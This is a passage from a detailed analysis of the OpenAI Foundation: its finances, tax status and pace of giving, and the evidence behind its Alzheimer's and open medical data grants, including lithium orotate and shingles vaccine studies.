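| $140.2 billion (filed value) | 0.71% | 25.81% | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| $280.4 billion (double) | 0.36% | 25.91% | 8.9% | 23.7% |

The Foundation could raise $1 billion by selling a small part of its stake at any value in the table. Even at half the filed value, it would keep more than 98% of the stake. At the filed value, a 10% discount for private buyers would raise the part sold only from 0.71% to 0.79%. The price matters much more for the $25 billion, which would take more than a third of the stake at the lowest value and less than a tenth at the highest.

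The company's fundraising reduces the Foundation's percentage far more than a $1 billion sale would. When a company issues new shares, each existing owner holds a smaller percentage of the total, which is called dilution. Microsoft's share, for example, fell from about 32.5% to 27% over the funding rounds that preceded the recapitalization, The American Bazaar reported.

In February 2026 the company raised another $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Converge Digest's *OpenAI raises $110B, locks in 5 GW of NVIDIA AI capacity* puts the company's value at $730 billion before the new money, or $840 billion including it. An owner with 26% beforehand would have had about 22.6% afterward (26% × 730 / 840). That drop of 3.4 percentage points is about 18 times the drop in the Foundation's stake if it sold $1 billion of shares at the filed value.

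Dilution does not reduce the value of an owner's stake if the new investors pay a fair price. Both 26% of $730 billion and 22.6% of $840 billion come to about $190 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion" after the round, which is roughly consistent. The difference may be rounding, or the company may have issued other shares since October, such as to staff. The stake had gained at least $50 billion in value since the recapitalization, though its percentage probably shrank.

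### The danger of owning one thing

Critics want the Foundation to sell some of its OpenAI shares and buy other assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, planned to press for this as protection against an AI bubble bursting.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presented the nonprofit's financial tie to the company as an advantage, because its stake gains value as the company succeeds. Holding the stake has been profitable so far. If the Foundation had sold a tenth of it for $13 billion in October 2025, it would have missed a gain of roughly $6 billion by February. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is a precedent. It controls drug companies and funds research from its ownership stake, an arrangement more common in Europe.

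But the foundation's stake can also lose value if the company does poorly, and the company's recent results were weaker. At the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, unchanged from two months earlier, and its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to articles on the site that published EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The company must grow a lot to justify a target price of up to $1 trillion, though one slow quarter does not mean its value will crash.

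The case for keeping the shares also depends on which problems the Foundation expects to face. If AI took over many jobs, OpenAI would probably be very profitable, and the Foundation would have more money just when workers needed help. But if one of OpenAI's own models caused a disaster, the shares could lose much of their value just as the need for AI resilience grew. A charity that takes the risk of such a disaster seriously should have some money that does not depend on OpenAI.

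At the filed value, the Foundation could raise $5 billion by selling less than 4% of its stake. Kept in safe bonds, that money would pay for five years of grants at $1 billion a year, whatever happened to OpenAI.

### The $25 billion commitment

Taylor announced the Foundation's larger commitment with the recapitalization, saying that it would "initially focus" on spending $25 billion on two purposes:

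- **Health and curing diseases.** The Foundation would pay for work toward faster diagnosis, better treatments and cures, starting with open health datasets and funding for scientists.
- **Technical solutions to AI resilience.** Taylor compared this to the cybersecurity industry that grew up to protect banks, hospitals and power grids on the internet, and said that AI needed a similar layer of protection.

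The $25 billion commitment was about 19% of the stake's value at the time. Because the amount is fixed, it shrinks relative to the stake as the company's value grows, and by February 2026 it was closer to 13%. *USD1 billion is not enough* raises the possibility that a crash could make the commitment impossible to keep. The stake would have to lose about 82% of its filed value before it was worth less than $25 billion. But the Foundation could struggle to raise the money well before that, because it would be selling a large holding when few people wanted to buy.

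OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy details of the commitment's timeline. Without a deadline, the Foundation could spend the money over five years or fifty and still keep its pledge.

Of the $1 billion, only the spending on disease and AI resilience counts toward this commitment, unless the Foundation has widened its purposes.

The Foundation may already have widened its second purpose a little. In October 2025 that purpose was "technical solutions" to AI resilience, but in March 2026 Taylor dropped those words and put research on how AI affects children under the same heading. Such research is worth paying for, but much of it is not technical in the way that cybersecurity is.

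If the Foundation spent only the promised minimum in the first year, at least $24 billion of the larger commitment would remain. Spending the rest at $1 billion a year would take at least another 24 years.

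## Deciding how much to give each year

The $1 billion pledge is far more than the OpenAI Foundation used to give, but a small fraction of what it owns.

| Yardstick | Amount | How the $1 billion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2024 | $7.6 million | About 130 times as much |
| Grants in 2025 | About $41 million | About 24 times as much |
| Assets at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | 0.6% |
| The earlier, larger commitment | $25 billion | 4%, or 25 years at this pace |
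| 5% of the assets, the usual minimum for a private foundation | $8.4 billion | About 12% |
| The Gates Foundation's budget for 2026 | $9 billion | About 11% |

The first two rows make the Foundation look more generous than it should. The nonprofit had one employee in 2024, according to OpenAI's tax filing for that year (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*), so almost any serious program would have been a very large increase. Outside funders were already judging it by its wealth. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the $40.5 million round of December 2025 was "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. That round was 0.03% of the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at the time, and the March pledge, though far larger, was still under 1%.

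The percentage of assets also has a flaw, because it moves with the share price. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which would bring the same pledge down to 0.5%. The percentage is still the better measure of effort, since it compares the gift with what the donor could afford.

### The 5% rule and why it does not apply

US tax law divides charities into private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, and public charities, which typically get it from many donors or from government. Congress tightened the rules for private foundations in 1969, partly because donors were taking tax deductions for money that then sat in foundations for decades. A private foundation must now pay out about 5% of the average value of its investments each year, and has until the end of the following year to pay it. Grants and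 reasonable running costs count toward this amount. A foundation that falls short owes a 30% tax on the shortfall.

Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion, or $7 billion if the warrant is left out. Even if the rule applied, the Foundation might owe less, because the calculation excludes assets that a charity uses directly for its charitable purpose. Its lawyers could argue that it holds the company's shares to steer AI development, not as an investment. That argument would be harder to make for shares it plans to sell.

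The OpenAI Foundation escapes the rule because it qualifies as a public charity, and it does so on surprisingly little money. Its 2024 filing relies on a test of public support over five years:

public support ÷ total support = $7,693,730 ÷ $8,868,826 = 86.75%

To keep its tax status, the charity must get at least a third of its total support from the public. Total support is gifts plus income such as interest and dividends. More than 99% of the gifts came in 2020 and 2023. The tax status of a charity with $167 billion therefore depends on about $7.7 million in donations.

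The formula leaves out gains from selling assets. The Foundation can therefore sell $1 billion of shares without affecting the result, but a $1 billion dividend from the company would be so much larger than the gifts that the percentage would fall below 1%. A donation from the company would have a similar effect, because a gift from a single business counts as public support only up to 2% of the total. This gives the Foundation a reason to raise cash by selling shares.

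The test also makes it harder to move money into safer assets. If the Foundation put $5 billion into bonds paying 4%, it would earn $200 million a year in interest, and would eventually need about $100 million a year in public donations to stay above a third. Cash waiting to be paid out as grants also earns interest. Without new gifts, the Foundation could have earned only about $9 million in interest across 2025 and 2026 before it fell below a third for the five years ending in 2026. At 4%, $225 million would earn that much in a year.

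If the Foundation's public support fell below a third, it would not automatically become a private foundation. A charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status through the next, and one with as little as 10% public support can qualify if it shows other signs of serving and answering to the public. The Foundation could also ask the public for donations. But the large gift of 2023 will drop out of the five-year window in 2028, so the Foundation will need new money to keep its status on the present basis.

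Some commentators speculated that the recapitalization had already turned the nonprofit into a private foundation. Aprill, a scholar in residence at UCLA's law school, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. Aprill also has concerns about some current rules for both kinds of charity. Eldar of UC Berkeley and Orberg of Copenhagen Business School criticize the law more broadly, finding that the United States limits private foundations strictly but lets other nonprofits control businesses "with few safeguards against outside-investor influence".

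Reclassifying the Foundation as a private foundation would be a clumsy way to get it to give more. A private foundation and its insiders generally may not together hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares, so the Foundation might have to sell part of its stake and perhaps surrender the special shares through which it appoints OpenAI's directors. The public would get larger grants but could lose the nonprofit's control over safety. The board could avoid this trade-off by voluntarily adopting a 5% target, since public charities may give as much as they like.

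### What other large funders give

The Gates Foundation set a record budget of $9 billion for 2026, which is nearly 12% of its $77 billion endowment at the end of 2024 and more than twice the legal minimum. It can spend at this rate because it plans to close by the end of 2045 and Bill Gates is still adding money. A foundation meant to last forever could not sustain that rate unless its investments did extremely well.

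The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that owns drug companies, is a closer match. In 2024 it awarded about 10 billion Danish kroner ($1.4 billion), or about 1% of its assets of around $150 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 0.6% is therefore low but not bizarre for a charity of this type. But the Danish foundation has a much longer record, while the OpenAI Foundation has given a figure for only one year. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation's yearly grants are large and predictable.

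A charity that mostly owns one company's shares can give away 5% a year, as the Lilly Endowment in Indiana does. It holds most of its wealth in the drug maker Eli Lilly and, as a private foundation, must follow the payout rule. But Eli Lilly is a listed company that pays dividends, so the endowment can raise cash much more easily than the owner of a private company's shares can.

### The case for giving slowly

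Economists who study the timing of gifts start by comparing the rate at which the donor's investments grow each year, r, with the rate at which the good a dollar can do shrinks, d. Waiting a year is better only if (1 + r) × (1 − d) is greater than 1. With growth of 7%, giving now is better if the good a dollar can do falls by more than about 6.5% a year.

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, argues that patient donors should often wait to give. Most people and governments prefer benefits soon, so they tend to neglect investment for the distant future. A donor who cares equally about later generations can do more good by making those investments.

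OpenAI's shares have so far grown much faster than 7%. The stake rose from $130 billion in October 2025 to almost $200 billion in September 2026, a gain of about 50%. At that rate, waiting would do more good than giving now unless a dollar lost more than a third of its usefulness in a year. But the share price already reflects the growth investors expect, so last year's gain is a poor forecast of next year's. The gain also means the Foundation could have afforded larger grants. If it had given away 5% of the stake that year, it would still have ended the year far richer than it began.

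A better reason for caution is that the OpenAI Foundation is new. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. The Gates Foundation has more than 2,000 employees, about one for every $4 million it spends. At that ratio, the OpenAI Foundation would need around 250 people to give $1 billion a year and about 2,000 to give $8.4 billion. Its call for applicants lists 20 or so roles.

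A foundation can also give a lot of money with a small staff. The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave more than $7 billion in 2025 with a small team, mostly as large gifts that established nonprofits could spend as they chose. That approach suits hospitals, universities and charities with a good record. It works less well when the Foundation wants something nobody is doing yet, such as a new system for detecting engineered viruses, because someone has to design the project and find people to run it.

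Whether enough good recipients exist also depends on the field. Medical research could absorb far more than $1 billion, as the US National Institutes of Health alone has a budget of more than $45 billion a year. AI safety research is a much smaller field, so a sudden large increase in funding could go to weak projects or simply raise the pay of the same few experts. The Foundation approved its first $1 billion in eight months, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. It was evidently able to find recipients, but that doesn't show how good the grants are.

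Wanting to learn before spending is a better reason to give slowly at first than to give slowly for a decade, because funders learn mostly by making grants and watching what happens. A foundation that kept its money for five years would know more about AI but not much more about which of its own grants work.

### The case for giving fast

The strongest reason to give quickly comes from OpenAI's own forecasts. Taylor presented the recapitalization as a way to get major resources to the nonprofit before AGI arrives. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman has since said that he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain finds the slow pace of giving surprising for that reason. Altman has a commercial interest in sounding confident, and AGI is a loose term. But he sits on the Foundation's board, which would have trouble defending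 spreading $25 billion over 25 years if it took his forecast seriously.

The risk of catastrophe does not by itself determine how much to give each year. Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years is about 5% a year. If such a disaster made money worthless, a donor would need growth of only about 6% a year to offset that risk, and OpenAI's shares could well grow that fast.

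The case for waiting is weaker because much of this money is meant to prevent harm. Better protection against engineered diseases is valuable before an attack, and later growth in the shares can't pay for it retroactively. For such work, the usefulness of a dollar could fall by far more than 5% a year as AI improves. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this problem in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assuming that research and influence build up over time, and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now.

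The same reasoning applies less strongly to the other programs. If AI puts many people out of work, they will need help when it happens, and a richer Foundation could then give more. Each year of delay harms Alzheimer's patients, but better AI may soon make research cheaper, so a dollar could buy more discovery in 2029 than today. Large datasets and clinical trials take years to organize, however, so the Foundation would have to pay for those early to benefit from better AI later.

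The Foundation's shares could crash, which some people see as another reason to give quickly. Novo Nordisk's share price fell by almost half in 2025, which shows how fast a charity tied to one successful company can lose money on paper. That risk is a reason to sell shares, but the Foundation could sell now and spend the proceeds over ten years. It would need to choose the new assets carefully, because bonds produce the interest that endangers its tax status. Shares that pay little or no dividend would avoid this problem.

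Early grants can also prepare organizations to use later ones. If few groups can use $50 million well in 2026, the Foundation can train researchers, pay for laboratories and help small organizations hire managers, so that more groups can by 2029. The shortage of recipients is therefore partly a reason to start sooner. This approach works only if the Foundation keeps giving. An organization that doubles its staff on a two-year grant may have to lay people off when the money stops, so recipients need to know roughly what to expect in later years.

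$1 billion is therefore a defensible amount for the first year, when the organization had almost no staff, but it would be a poor permanent level. If the Foundation doubled its giving annually, it would give $8 billion in the fourth year, roughly 5% of its assets at the end of 2025. It could raise spending fastest on preventing AI-related disasters, where delay does the most harm, and more slowly where it has time to learn. OpenAI did not answer The Chronicle of Philanthropy's questions in January about what it expected to give each year relative to its assets. Publishing a second-year figure well above $1 billion would be the clearest sign that the Foundation sees the first year's amount as a starting point.

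## Grants for Alzheimer's research

The OpenAI Foundation's first medical program focuses on Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia. In April 2026, Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was finalizing "more than $100 million in grants this month" for six research institutions. That is about a tenth of the $1 billion pledge.

Trefethen did not list the six or say how much each would get. He named five collaborators: the Arc Institute, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the nonprofit EvE Bio and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He also quoted a researcher at Harvard Medical School, which may be the sixth. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, described the money as a single $100 million grant, but Trefethen described several grants.

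### Why the Foundation chose Alzheimer's

Trefethen argued that Alzheimer's is a huge problem that is growing as populations age, and that its complexity makes it a good fit for AI. At any given age, people are now less likely to die of heart disease, infections or some cancers than they were a few decades ago. But the age-adjusted death rate from Alzheimer's has risen slightly since 1960, according to Local News Matters. The growing number of old people adds further to the burden.

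Alzheimer's is less neglected than many of Trefethen's earlier causes were. Governments and drug companies have spent more than $100 billion on research into it, according to Arc Institute's *Arc's Alzheimer’s Disease Initiative*. The Foundation's first grants total about a thousandth of that, so they can make a large difference only if they pay for work that others have not funded.

Trefethen also wrote that researchers had tested over 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000 and that almost all had failed or had unwanted side effects. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) puts the failure rate for all drug candidates at 90%. At that rate, 100 candidates would produce about ten successes. But according to AARP's *Lithium reverses memory loss in mice*, only two approved drugs slow Alzheimer's, and only people in its early stages can take them.

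Those two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that forms clumps called plaques in the brain. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Dutchen noted in the Harvard Medical School article *Could Lithium Explain — and Treat — Alzheimer's Disease?* that such drugs typically do not restore lost memory. Trefethen's "almost all" is therefore fair. The Arc Institute's stronger claim, that no treatment has changed the "fundamental course" of the disease, is true only if slowing it slightly does not count as changing its course.

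Trefethen blames the failures on the disease's many causes: genes, misfolded proteins, inflammation and failing connections between neurons, all interacting with a person's environment over decades. Another explanation is that drug companies tested many similar drugs against amyloid, often in people whose brains already had extensive damage. If that was the main mistake, researchers needed a wider range of targets and earlier treatment more than better analysis. The Foundation's program could help with both, since it includes searching for new targets and for earlier signs of disease.

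### Mapping the causes

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center in Palo Alto, is studying how the many causes of Alzheimer's interact. Its scientists grow organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of human brain cells. Some contain microglia, the brain's immune cells, as well as neurons. They then disturb the organoids, for instance by changing a gene, provoking an immune reaction or altering the cells' metabolism, and measure how the cells respond.

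These experiments can test for cause and effect, which patient records usually can't. Records might show that people with Alzheimer's tend to have both inflammation and a certain gene variant, but the two could occur together by coincidence. If scientists change only the gene and inflammation follows, they have evidence that the change caused it, at least in an organoid.

Researchers have linked hundreds of genes to the disease, and nobody could test every combination, because 300 genes can form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Arc's team therefore works in cycles. It picks disturbances that seem important from patient data, measures the results, trains an AI model on them and uses the model to help choose the next experiments. Silvana Konermann, who runs the institute, told the Foundation that each cycle gives "a sharper causal picture" of where the paths to disease meet.

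Arc wants to find those meeting points. If dozens of risk genes all made microglia worse at clearing debris, for example, one drug that restored this ability might help patients whose disease began in different ways. Arc plans to test whether acting on its proposed targets reverses signs of disease in its models, and hopes to take at least one target toward clinical trials.

The organoid is the weak point because it is only months old, while Alzheimer's develops over decades in an aging brain with a blood supply and connections to the rest of the body. An AI model trained on organoids could become excellent at predicting how they behave without being much use for predicting what happens in patients. Arc reduces that risk by using patient data to choose its experiments, but only treating patients can show whether the model's predictions hold for them.

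### New drugs, open data and blood tests

The Institute for Protein Design would supply possible drugs. Its director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Protein designers use AI models to generate a protein shape that should bind to a chosen target, and then a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Baker says his institute has already made molecules that bind to, alter or break down important Alzheimer's targets. Neurologists and neuroscientists at Mass General Brigham are to work with the designers.

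Trefethen expects AI-designed molecules to succeed more often than earlier ones, but he acknowledges that researchers must first test them in cells, tissues and animals. Proteins are also large, and the blood-brain barrier keeps most large molecules out. Even a molecule that worked as designed would not help if it acted on the wrong target. Several earlier drugs lowered amyloid as intended, but patients got no better. Protein design therefore depends heavily on work like Arc's to identify the right targets.

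EvE Bio's task is to produce open data on what drugs do. It dispenses tiny amounts of many compounds onto plates and measures how each one acts on a range of biological targets. A drug that acts on an unexpected target might have an unknown side effect or a new use, and AI models can learn from thousands of such results. The Foundation also wants to expand studies that follow people over many years, and to persuade biotech companies to make their existing data public.

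UCSF aims to find better biomarkers, measurable signs of disease such as the level of a protein in the blood. US regulators cleared the first blood test for Alzheimer's in 2025. UCSF would use AI to look for patterns across many proteins, to improve diagnosis and show sooner whether a drug is working. Researchers could also add such tests to trials for other diseases. If a heart drug also lowered an Alzheimer's biomarker, they would find out without organizing a new trial.

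Biomarkers could shorten trials by years, because memory declines slowly and test scores vary from day to day. But they can also be misleading, as with lecanemab, which clears a great deal of amyloid from patients' brains but only somewhat slows their decline. Before doctors can rely on a new marker, researchers need to show that when a treatment changes it, patients do better too.

The last part of the program involves testing treatments whose patents have expired. No company can expect to recover the cost of a large trial if its competitors can sell the same product. The Foundation also wants to use AI to study anonymized patient records and people's online accounts of their experiences. Researchers can get ideas from online accounts, but people who improve after taking a pill may be more likely to write about it, and many would have had good months without it.

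Trefethen gave two examples of treatments that need better evidence, lithium orotate and the older shingles vaccine. He did not say that the Foundation was paying for a trial of either.

### Lithium orotate

Doctors have used lithium for decades to treat bipolar disorder, usually as lithium carbonate. The idea that ordinary brains need a little of it is much newer. Bruce Yankner's team at Harvard Medical School measured 27 metals in brain tissue from people who had died with Alzheimer's, with mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that often come before dementia) or with neither, according to NIH's *Lithium levels tied to Alzheimer’s disease and dementia* (2025). Lithium was the only metal whose level differed significantly in people with mild impairment. It was lower in a region that handles memory and decisions, and amyloid plaques had trapped some of what was left.

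The team then fed a low-lithium diet to healthy mice and to mice bred to develop features of Alzheimer's. Reducing lithium in the cortex by about 50% was enough to cause harmful changes, according to *Pandora’s Box* (2025), a digest of psychiatric research. The Alzheimer's mice developed more plaques and tangles of tau, another protein linked to the disease, and their memory got worse. Healthy older mice also lost memory.

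To put the lithium back, Yankner's team compared 16 lithium salts to find one that plaques would not trap, and chose lithium orotate, which is already sold as a supplement. A low dose in drinking water reduced plaques and tangles in the Alzheimer's mice and restored their memory, while lithium carbonate had little effect. Dutchen reported that the effective dose was about a thousandth of the usual psychiatric dose, and mice that took it for almost their whole adult lives showed no sign of poisoning.

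The human tissue cannot show whether losing lithium helps cause Alzheimer's. Since plaques trap lithium, at least some of the loss must come after the disease has begun. The mouse experiments test cause and effect, but mice do not naturally get Alzheimer's, and treatments that worked in mice have often failed in people. Yankner's team replied that mouse and human brains contain similar levels of lithium, Psychiatric Times (2025) reported. This makes the dose more relevant to people but does not resolve the differences between the disease in mice and in humans.

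Trials of other lithium salts in people have had mixed results. A 2015 analysis pooled three trials with 232 participants and found that lithium slowed decline. A later analysis led by the psychiatrist Taro Kishi found no significant benefit over a placebo, ScienceBlog reported.

In the newest trial, *Low-Dose Lithium for Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Gildengers, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 41 people lithium carbonate and 39 a placebo for two years. They chose six main measures in advance, including memory, brain volume and a protein in the blood. None met their threshold for statistical significance (P < 0.01). Verbal memory came closest, falling by 0.73 points a year on lithium and 1.42 on the placebo (P = 0.05). More than a third of the participants stopped taking their pills early.

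This trial provides little evidence about lithium orotate. If Yankner is right, plaques would trap much of the lithium carbonate before it could help. Of the 75 participants whose amyloid status was known, 54 did not have significant amyloid, so many of them probably did not have Alzheimer's. Gildengers and colleagues saw hints of a larger benefit in the 21 with significant amyloid. That fits the idea that people with plaques are short of lithium, but it counts slightly against the claim that plaques make carbonate useless, unless the dose was high enough for sufficient lithium to escape the plaques.

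Some psychiatrists think the idea is wrong. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, a review of lithium's uses, compares it to claiming that a thousandth of a normal LSD dose prevents depression. It also notes that no one has shown that such low concentrations of lithium block GSK-3, the enzyme through which many researchers think lithium protects the brain. This is a serious objection to that explanation, but it doesn't account for the mice that got worse when they lost a similarly tiny amount of lithium, so other laboratories need to repeat those experiments.

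Two human trials of lithium orotate were due to start in 2026. Yankner was working on one with Mass General and Brigham and Women's Hospital and expected it to begin in the spring, according to Harvard Gazette's *An Alzheimer’s breakthrough 10 years in the making* (2026). He credited "enlightened philanthropy" for the speed, and two of his large federal grants were about to end. He said this in January, before the Foundation announced its grants, so other donors may have paid for the trial.

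Johns Hopkins University planned the other trial, for 40 people with early Alzheimer's. Tundra Space's *LiO-AD*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a nine-week treatment period and a completion date of August 2029. The researchers will check whether people tolerate the pills and whether lithium reaches the fluid around the brain, but nine weeks is too short to show whether lithium slows dementia.

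The dose is also much higher than the one in the mouse experiments. The target of 720 mg of lithium orotate a day contains roughly 30 mg of lithium, close to the about 37 mg in the average dose that Gildengers and colleagues used. A good result would show that people can take this much orotate safely, but not whether a tiny dose is enough. Yankner has warned people not to take lithium on their own before trials show that it is safe and works.

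### The shingles vaccine

The evidence for the shingles vaccine comes from studies of people, and much of it comes from how Wales set eligibility. In 2013, Wales began offering the vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933. Anyone born earlier could never get it under the program. People born a week apart should otherwise be much the same, so the cutoff divided them almost at random.

In *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, Eyting and colleagues used health records to compare people born on either side of that date. Only 0.01% of those born a week too early to be eligible got the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later. Since fewer than half of the eligible people took it, the researchers scaled up the difference in dementia diagnoses between the groups to estimate the vaccine's effect. They found that it reduced the chance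 of a diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth.

That means about one diagnosis avoided for every 29 people vaccinated. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points, or from one diagnosis avoided per 167 people vaccinated to one per 14.

Later studies make it less likely that the Welsh result was a fluke. The same group found a similar effect in records from 65 Australian general practices, where people who turned 80 just before November 2016 missed out on a free vaccine (*Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* describes the method). The group has also found the pattern in Canada, England and New Zealand, according to AARP's *Shingles Vaccine May Reduce Risk for Dementia and Slow Decline*.

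One possible flaw is that people who avoid shingles see their doctors less, and so have fewer chances to be diagnosed with dementia. A follow-up in Wales, *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease*, makes this less plausible. Among people who already had dementia, those who got the vaccine were less likely to die of it, which fewer doctor visits would not explain.

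These studies used an older vaccine that contains a weakened live virus. Many countries, including the United States, have since switched to a newer one. Brown University's *Study suggests shingles vaccine may lower dementia risk* (2026) reports that researchers at Brown and other universities found that the newer vaccine was also linked to a lower risk of dementia. They used existing records to imitate a trial as closely as they could, but people had chosen whether to get the vaccine. CIDRAP's *Shingles vaccine may protect against dementia* reported that the lead researcher, Hayes, said the vaccinated group seemed "a little bit healthier" and the team lacked a good definition of a new dementia diagnosis. The Welsh evidence is stronger because eligibility depended on date of birth.

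None of these studies shows how a vaccine would protect the brain. It might stop the shingles virus from causing inflammation, prevent strokes that sometimes follow shingles, or change the immune system more broadly. The Welsh researchers found no sign that the benefit was limited to one type of dementia, so it may not be specific to Alzheimer's. A broader benefit would still help patients, and the Foundation's program covers related dementias, but it would make the vaccine less useful as a clue to the causes of Alzheimer's.

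Pascal Geldsetzer, who led the Welsh and Australian research, has been trying to raise money from philanthropists for a randomized trial of the older vaccine. He told Doximity, a website for doctors, that it would be "a very simple trial" because people need the vaccine only once and doctors know it is safe. The trial would closely match the Foundation's stated aim of testing off-patent treatments, but the Foundation does not appear to have announced support for it.

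### Can AI speed up the search for treatments?

Trefethen wrote that AI is "uniquely suited" to Alzheimer's because it can reason across symptoms, biological measurements and drug tests together. Other funders make a similar case. AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative doubles $1M prize competition for agentic AI solutions* describes a contest for AI agents that analyze Alzheimer's research. The organizers argue that researchers already have large amounts of data, but that much of it is scattered or too big for traditional methods. They had planned one grand prize but awarded two because the entries were better than expected, though the awards don't show that the tools have helped patients.

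Skeptics reply that analysis is not what slows medicine. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* welcomed the grants but credited medical progress mostly to money, scientists, patients and years of experiments. In the lithium carbonate trial, for example, Gildengers and colleagues began assessing volunteers in February 2018 and published in March 2026, just over eight years later. Recruitment took four and a half years, partly because of the pandemic, and the last participants then needed two years of treatment. Analysis and publication took only about 19 months, so the trial would have taken more than six years even if AI had done both in a day.

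AI might also have found suitable volunteers faster, since the team assessed 170 people and only 80 started treatment. But it could not have shortened the two-year wait to see whose memory declined.

AI could still speed up the search by helping researchers choose better drugs to test, even if no single trial gets faster. If one candidate in ten works, researchers need ten trials on average to find a good drug. If AI raised that to two in ten, they would need five. For Alzheimer's, where the success rate has been much lower, better choices could prevent decades of failed trials. Nobody has yet shown that AI improves the odds this much for Alzheimer's, and finding out will take many completed trials.

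The discoveries behind the two treatments Trefethen picked as examples don't seem to have depended on modern AI. Yankner's team found the lithium shortage by measuring metals in donated brains, a project that took ten years. Geldsetzer's group found the vaccine effect by noticing that eligibility for the vaccine depended on date of birth and applying a standard statistical method.

The Foundation largely accepts the skeptics' point about data. Mahajan and Trefethen contrast biology with parts of mathematics, where AI can make discoveries that people can check without collecting new data. In medicine, they expect many breakthroughs to need "more observations of the world". The Alzheimer's grants fit this view, since Arc and EvE Bio produce new laboratory data and UCSF's biomarkers could shorten trials. The program is therefore more sensible than the claim that AI is uniquely suited to the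 disease. The program's main limit is that late-stage trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a single drug, and a few such trials would cost more than all the grants announced so far.

### What would count as success

Trefethen warned that some experiments would have negative results, but he set no deadlines or numerical targets. The table lists possible tests that outsiders could apply. The dates are rough estimates, except for the Johns Hopkins trial.

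| Work | A good sign | A bad sign | When it could be clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc's map of causes | The model predicts new experiments correctly, and other laboratories confirm its targets | It does no better than simple statistics, or its targets fail in animals | 2027 to 2029 |
| AI-designed proteins | They reach the brain and slow disease in animals | They bind their targets in a dish but do nothing in animals | 2027 to 2029, with trials in people later |
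| EvE Bio's open data | Other scientists use the data to find drug effects that hold up | Few people use the data | 2027 or 2028 |
| UCSF's biomarkers | Changes in a marker predict which patients will do better | Treatments change the marker but patients decline as before | Around 2030 |
| Lithium orotate at Johns Hopkins | Lithium reaches the fluid around the brain without serious side effects | It does not get there, or people cannot tolerate it | August 2029 |
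| A randomized shingles vaccine trial | Fewer vaccinated people develop dementia | Both groups develop it equally often | Mid-2030s, if someone pays for it soon |

The vaccine trial would take a long time because dementia develops slowly. If the Welsh estimate is right, about 17.5% of unvaccinated people would be diagnosed with dementia within seven years, compared with 14% of vaccinated people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group. They would have to recruit more than that because many people of that age would die or drop out. A trial that measured early memory loss or a reliable biomarker could finish sooner.

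In April Trefethen said that he expected to make further Alzheimer's grants throughout 2026. In early November, the ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's news page went back to about July, and none was about new Alzheimer's grants, though the foundation may have made some without announcing them there. It does not appear to have published any results from the first round, which is unsurprising after seven months. Its next large science program, in September, was for medical data on many diseases.

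## Grants for open medical data and high-burden diseases

On 15 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced Public Data for Health, a program that pays researchers to create or rescue medical datasets and share them widely. The first grants total more than $125 million and go to nonprofits and universities. The Alzheimer's program also produces some open data, for instance through EvE Bio, but Public Data for Health covers many diseases. Mahajan and Trefethen describe its range as "from molecules, to epidemiology, to regulatory knowledge".

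The Foundation named three projects as examples and gave no amounts. The largest known grant is $40 million to the University of North Carolina, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). That is nearly a third of the total, which leaves at least $85 million for the other two projects and for recipients the announcement did not name.

### Why medicine needs new observations

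The program is based on Mahajan and Trefethen's view that AI can make discoveries in mathematics without new data but often can't in medicine. If an AI model predicts that a molecule will reach the brain, someone still has to give the molecule to an animal or a person and measure what happens.

The best precedent is AlphaFold2, a DeepMind model that in 2020 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive started in 1971 that holds structures scientists have worked out in the laboratory. DeepMind then entered it in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold2's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments.

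DeepMind needed the archive to have enough training data, and without the contest, outsiders could have suspected that the model had memorized known structures.

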